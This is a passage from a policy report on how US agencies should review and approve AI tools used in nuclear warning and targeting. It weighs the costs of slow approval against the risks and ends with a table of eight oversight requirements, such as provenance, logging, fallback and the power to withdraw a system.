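Mishra and Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, note that nuclear planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. This is a good standard for a program that checks whether two sensors agree, but a large language model cannot meet it. In a 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller recommended research into fail-safe protocols for AI in high-consequence uses.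 To fail safely, a warning system would have to report that it has stopped working and hand over to people who can still do the job. If it only fell silent, a leader may take silence to mean that no attack is under way.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is more optimistic about uses such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, but warns that some risks are inherent in machine learning. If so, approval should depend on what an error could cause as well as how a system scored in tests. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers in October 2026 to write robust safeguards into the 2027 act. Its case for a statute is strong because officials can easily waive their own policies.

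### The case for lighter approval

Extensive approval requirements delay the use of helpful software. If analysts had time to open only one image in ten, they would find about ten of every 100 launchers photographed by satellite, even if they recognised every launcher in the images they opened. A model with the 67 percent sensitivity of the garrison example would flag 67. If approval took a year, the agency would overlook dozens of launchers it could have found.

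Slow approval can also keep worse software in use. If a review takes nine months and developers release a better model every year, staff would have the newest one for only three months before its successor appeared. An analyst with a deadline but no approved tool may use an unapproved one, which leaves no record to check.

Some officials and lawmakers share this concern. Cotton complained that slow security approvals kept STRATCOM's staff from using all their sources. In Section 1521 of the 2026 act, Congress ordered deadlines for officials who approve cloud software. The Senate committee wants to simplify security reviews to get software to users sooner. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the security framework under Section 1513 must also account for the risk of slowing progress.

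A related argument is that caution gives rivals an advantage. This argument is strongest for software that finds targets, since a country that locates its opponent's launchers first may be able to destroy them. It is weaker for software that interprets a possible nuclear attack, because a faster Russian warning system would not make American warnings less accurate. Americans could also die if that system led Russian officers to believe a false alarm. The United States benefits when Russia's warning system is reliable, and would have benefited in 1995 if Russian radar operators had received Norway's notice of a rocket launch.

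The objections to heavy approval therefore support a quick process for only some tools. An agency could approve an image-search model within weeks if analysts use it only to choose which images to open. It could require much more scrutiny before any AI finding about a rival's intentions reaches a leader. Tools that need longer review could run in shadow operation in the meantime to gather evidence for that review.

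However, a tool's output can be used outside the category the tool was reviewed for. A label from an image-search model can become a count in an analyst's report and then a statement in the president's briefing. Software that passed only the lighter review can therefore end up supporting a nuclear launch decision without anyone breaking a rule. The lighter review is safe only if the finding stays marked as coming from such a tool, so that someone who uses it later knows to apply the stricter checks.

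### Requirements for AI findings in a nuclear warning

The table lists eight requirements for any AI finding that could change what a leader hears about a possible nuclear attack. The last column covers only published US rules. The proposals come from people with different aims. Several were writing about weapons or intelligence in general, so some of the requirements extend their ideas to nuclear warning.

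| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Who proposes or supports it | Does a published rule compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provenance:** record each finding's sources and what AI did to them | One informant's report appears as two, or a chatbot's guess looks like a source's statement | Shanahan, Dumbacher | Partly. Directive 206 covers sources in finished analysis, and Americans for Responsible Innovation says Section 6602 covers AI data |
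| **Independent confirmation:** check the finding against evidence with unrelated errors | Two models make the same mistake, or one decoy fools every camera | Chambers and colleagues for missile warning, Zhang and colleagues for sensors | Standing practice for missile warning, but none of the rules above requires it for strategic warning |
| **Stated uncertainty:** report how likely the finding is and how solid its basis is | A leader treats a chain of doubtful findings as one established fact | Pierson, who notes the lack of doctrine on machine errors | Partly. Directive 203 covers finished analysis but was not written for AI |
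| **Tested limits of use:** approve a system only for tasks and conditions in which testers have measured it | A model trained in summer misses launchers under snow | NGA's former chief AI officer, in The Cipher Brief | Partly. Sections 1533 and 6603 call for testing standards, without public error limits |
| **Independent approval:** have people outside the development team decide whether to use it | Developers choose test cases that flatter their system | The Senate committee and Schiff's bill, both for weapons | Only the review of autonomy in weapons under Directive 3000.09 |
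| **Logging:** keep inputs, outputs, model versions, human actions and near misses | Staff cannot reconstruct an error or warn others about it | The House, the Senate committee and Schiff | Partly. Section 6602 reportedly requires performance tracking, while incident reporting depends on the 2027 act |
| **Fallback:** keep trained people and separate data feeds ready | Staff lose trust in the model during a crisis and cannot do its work | Atlantic Council, and the Senate committee for manual control of weapons | None of the rules above requires it for AI analysis |
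| **Power to withdraw a system:** name an official who must suspend it when preset limits are crossed | A model keeps producing warnings after its accuracy has fallen | Schiff's bill comes closest, with monitoring and procedures to disable weapons | None of the rules above names such an official for warning tools |
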